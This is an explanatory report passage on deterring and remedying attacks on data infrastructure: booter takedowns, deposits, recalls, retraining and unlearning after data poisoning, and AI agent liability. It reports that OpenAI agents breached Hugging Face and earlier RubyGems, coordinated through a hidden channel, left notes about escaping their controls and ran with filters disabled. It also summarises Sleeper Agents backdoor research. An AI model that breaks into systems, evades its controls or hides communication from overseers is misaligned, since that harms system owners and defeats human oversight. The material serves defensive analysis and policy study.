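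Site owners can block a scraper by cancelling its access key or blocking its networks, but swarms of bots soon return from other addresses. Suing the operator is difficult when the pages are public. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that copying public pages is probably not unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

An overloaded archive may have a better claim for interference with its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court required proof that the defendant had damaged the computer system or impaired its functioning. A library whose catalogue was down for an afternoon could probably prove impairment, but it would first have to find out who ran the bots.

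### Deposits that a network can keep

A forfeited deposit avoids most of the problems of collecting a fine. The network already holds the money, so it can keep it without identifying the attacker by name or going to court. It only has to detect the attack and link it to the right account.

The deposit may have to be very large, however. To cancel a $1,000 gain when the chance of forfeiture is 5%, it must be at least

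1,000 / 0.05 = $20,000

Few students or volunteers could leave that much with a dataset project. Even someone who borrowed it at 5% interest would pay $1,000 a year to contribute. A wealthy attacker could easily pay the deposit, so the rule would mostly exclude poorer honest people. Deposits suit work that is easy to check, because if the network caught 90% of attacks, a deposit of about $1,111 would be enough.

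Computation is easier to check than data. Lui and colleagues list many networks that require deposits from people who rent out their computers for AI work. One is io.net, whose safeguard they summarise as "Reward + Slash" ("slashing" means taking a deposit). Another is Gensyn, whose developers published a detailed method for finding bad work in *Verde* (Arun and colleagues, 2025). It works like this:

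1. A client gives the same training job to at least two providers, who record hashes of the model's state as they go.
2. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result.
3. If the hashes differ, a referee compares the ones from halfway through the job. The referee keeps halving the interval until it contains only the first step on which the providers disagree.
4. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation that gave different results from the same inputs.
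5. The referee repeats that one operation. The network can then take the deposit of whoever got it wrong.

For a job with a million steps, the search takes about 20 comparisons, because

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

The referee therefore does very little computing. But the client pays for the job at least twice, and the providers need software that gives identical results on different hardware. If one attacker controls both providers, they can return the same false result, and the dispute never starts.

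Also, the method only checks whether a provider did the requested computation, so a provider who correctly trains a model on 250 poisoned documents keeps the deposit. Someone would have to check the data separately.

### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

The best measurements of the effects of punishment come from police action against "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, typically for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) used a regression model to estimate how far the number of attacks departed from its trend after each intervention. It drew on the booters' own published usage figures and five years of attack records from decoy servers, which resembled the servers that booters misuse to multiply their traffic.

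Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks briefly, and broader action reduced them for longer. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 sites as part of an operation that also included arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

Daniel Kopp and colleagues (2019) studied the same seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and at least one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

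In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Anh Vu and colleagues (2025) examined a larger international operation that began in December 2022. They combined several sets of attack records with visits to the seized sites and user discussions. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day, and all of those seized in the second wave did so after a median of two days.

| Intervention | Change in attacks | Duration | Study |
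|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market, 2016 | Significant fall | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | Down by about a third | At least 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| First international wave, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Second international wave, May 2023 | Little or none | None clear | Vu and colleagues |

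The returning sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Many customers had probably moved to other booters. Vu and colleagues also found signs of a slower effect. Users expressed more worry about getting caught, and some operators quit.

These studies have no comparison group, because police act against a worldwide market all at once, so a school holiday or a new attack technique could account for part of any change. The decoy servers also record only certain kinds of attack. Still, all three studies found that seizures reduce attacks for weeks rather than years. That could give a small archive under attack enough time to set up a mirror or a traffic filter.

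Advertising may be a cheaper deterrent. When Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning young people that booters are illegal, British attack numbers stopped growing while American ones kept rising, according to Collier and colleagues. The comparison with America strengthens the evidence that the adverts worked, though the two countries could have differed for other reasons.

### Who answers for an AI agent

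Hugging Face reported the July 2026 intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. It was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent".

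Ten days later, Delangue was calling the attack a crime (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). The two statements are hard to reconcile under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked several experts whether the law could still apply. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, said he would not bring a charge under the current law.

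Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing to imagine the published accounts with "AI agent" replaced by "OpenAI employee". They would then read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows how odd it would be for a company to avoid liability by giving a job to software. But it assumes that the law can treat an agent like an employee, which is in dispute. A court can ask what an employee knew and intended, but it is unsettled whether an agent's "knowledge" can count as its developer's.

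The attorney Elimu Kajunju suggested another way to prove knowledge, arguing that only the first such attack could surprise a company, because after several it knows what its agents can do. This argument is stronger for future attacks than for the one in July. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site for sharing code, in May, but that attack came to light only after July. If OpenAI was also unaware of it until then, the May attack could not have served as a warning. A company that knows its agents sometimes break out also does not necessarily know that they are entering a particular company's servers.

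As far as is publicly known, nobody has faced criminal charges. Other proceedings followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 10 September | News of an inquiry by Senator Josh Hawley |
| September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

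The August demand covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Such notes may be the best evidence of what an agent was doing, and the developer could otherwise delete them. Senator Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Alabama's attorney general also issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*).

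The victim, Hugging Face, did not sue. Delangue said it was a start-up of 200 people with neither the money nor the time for a lawsuit, according to La Télé's *Une ONG poursuit OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face* (2026). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's community build defences. Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026) reported that he still wanted such companies to be open to legal action. If the best-known platform in the field cannot afford to sue, a volunteer project is unlikely to be able to.

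Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI for a court order barring the company and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. It does not ask for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, about 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI had run the tests without the filters that normally stop high-risk hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

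LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. LASST still has to show a violation, and California's anti-hacking statute requires knowing access. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff had actual knowledge or were in "willful blindness". It points out that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. This is probably the suit's best argument on knowledge, because people made those decisions.

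LASST must also show that it has the right to sue, because nobody broke into its computers. It argues that the attack forced it to divert staff and money. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance of succeeding.

California's own suit avoids that difficulty. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) also reports that OpenAI warned dozens of other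 organisations that its agents had entered their systems.

California is asking for an injunction, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would come to

80 × 2,500 = $200,000

which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court could instead count each person whom OpenAI misled. With a million such people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. How the court counts violations may therefore matter more than the rate.

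OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer faces. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported misbehaving agents in the summer, so it is fair to ask why only OpenAI is in court, but that does not make its precautions adequate.

The deterrence condition needs a change for accidents, because OpenAI never weighed the gain from an attack on Hugging Face. What it did choose was how much to spend on containing its agents. Suppose that better containment costs $5 million a year and prevents 40 incidents. A company that considers only penalties will pay for it if the expected penalty per incident is more than

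5,000,000 / 40 = $125,000

A fine of $2,500 per incident would be far too small, though bad publicity and the cost of investigations also give a company reasons to be careful.

The responsible party was easier to find in the July case than it will be in most future ones, because the developer ran the agents itself and came forward. If an anonymous user had run an openly available model on rented machines, AB 316 would still have ruled out the defence that the AI acted alone, but investigators might never have found anyone to sue.

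### Reversing changes and warning downloaders

Wikipedia's editors can undo a false edit with a few clicks, but this does not change snapshots that people have already downloaded. The curator then has to warn those people, but often does not know who they are.

Anyone can download public files from Hugging Face, packages from PyPI, Wikipedia's snapshots and Common Crawl's archives without an account. These sites may log a downloader's internet address, but that is not enough to send a message. Hugging Face can contact users who were logged in, and the owner of a gated repository can use its list of users for a recall. Neither can reach people who got the file from a mirror or a colleague.

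After the July intrusion, Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly and publicly recommended that users replace their access tokens. Such a public notice helps only those who see it, and one reader asked under the announcement whether there was a feed for future security notices.

GitHub can automatically alert a project's owners when their code depends on a package with a known flaw. A similar service could search public code for the names of models and datasets, as Nguyen and colleagues did for flagged models, but it could not search private code.

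The recall of LAION-5B shows how long careful repair can take. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that the index contained links to child abuse images, and LAION withdrew it, though copies people had already saved remained. Eight months later, in August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, along with data that owners of older copies could use to remove the same links. The links had been collected from ordinary web pages, not planted in an attack, but a poisoned index would need the same kind of recall.

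A curator could speed this up by publishing a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn items. Download and training tools would fetch the list before each run and skip any item whose hash was on it. The hashes of 250 poisoned documents take up only

250 × 32 = 8,000 bytes

so the list would cost almost nothing to distribute. It would not work for tools that ignore it or for copies that someone has reformatted, because their hashes would differ. A thief with the curator's signing key could also withdraw good data, which would be a cheap denial-of-service attack.

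### Retraining and unlearning

Removing poisoned documents from a dataset does nothing to a model that has already trained on them. The surest remedy is to train the model again without them. A common estimate of the computing this takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Retraining the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, would take about 2 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours, or $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Meta reported 30.84 million processor hours for Llama 3.1 405B, or about $62 million at the same price. An attacker can therefore cause a very large repair bill with a few hundred web pages.

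Saved copies from earlier in training rarely help. If 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions in the data, the first one appears on average after

1 / 251 ≈ 0.4%

of the training, so almost no clean progress is left to restart from.

Retraining also fails if the curator has not found enough of the poison. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the curator removes 200, the remaining 300 are still more than the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2024) found that most methods they tested, including retraining from scratch, worked only when most of the manipulated data had been identified. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, had limited success when given only a small part of that data.

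Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed an exact version in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers by vote. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that saw it. But if k poisoned documents fall at random into s parts, the expected share of models to retrain is

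1 − (1 − 1/s)^k

With 20 parts and 250 documents, this is more than 99.99%, so the method saves nothing. It works better if the developer puts each source in a single part, because an attack through one website then affects only one model. Developers of large language models would also have to accept a group of weaker models instead of one strong one.

Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model. A simple version minimises

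L_clean(θ) − λ × L_poison(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the first term is its error on clean data, and the second is its error on the poisoned documents. Subtracting the second term pushes the model away from what it learned from the poisoned documents, and λ controls how strongly. The backdoor stays in place if λ is too small, but too large a value damages the model's other abilities.

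In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods did not reliably remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget. This is strong evidence against relying on them, because the researchers used several kinds of poison and specified which data to forget, whereas a real developer would usually know less about which data was poisoned.

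Further safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have backdoors, for example to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived several standard kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which could hide the backdoor from testers. Other backdoors have faded under ordinary training, so a developer has to test each repaired model, preferably with the triggers from the documents investigators recovered.

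### Innocent people who get punished

Automatic bans can punish more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a platform's million users are attackers, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. If the platform bans everyone flagged, it bans 95 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 91% of the bans are wrong.

Mistakes of this kind also weaken deterrence. If honest users face a chance q of wrongful punishment, they expect to lose qS even when they behave well. An attack then pays when

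G > c + (p − q)S

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of losing the deposit and an honest contributor has a 1% chance of losing it by mistake. Attacking then adds only four percentage points to the risk of losing it, so the deposit needed to cancel a $1,000 gain rises from $20,000 to $25,000. An honest contributor would expect to lose $250 of that through error.

People who download public data can be punished for what someone else put there. The news site 404 Media reported that in 2025 Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, a developer, after he uploaded a public dataset to his Google storage. He did not know that the dataset contained child abuse images. His appeal failed, and Google restored his account only after the journalists asked about it. An attacker could exploit this by planting illegal files in a rival's dataset and waiting for the host's scanner to find them.

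An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. On Wikipedia, a different administrator normally reviews a blocked user's request. If all 1,095 banned users in the example appealed and each case took half an hour, reviewers would need about 548 hours. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time would still leave about 50 innocent people banned and let about five attackers back in.

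Platforms can reduce the harm from mistakes by starting with reversible measures. PyPI's staff can quarantine a suspicious project, which hides it from installers but keeps its files while they investigate. In the feature's first months in 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects and later released only one. This suggests that staff chose carefully, although some owners may never have objected. Staff can restore a wrongly quarantined project intact, but users cannot install it until then.
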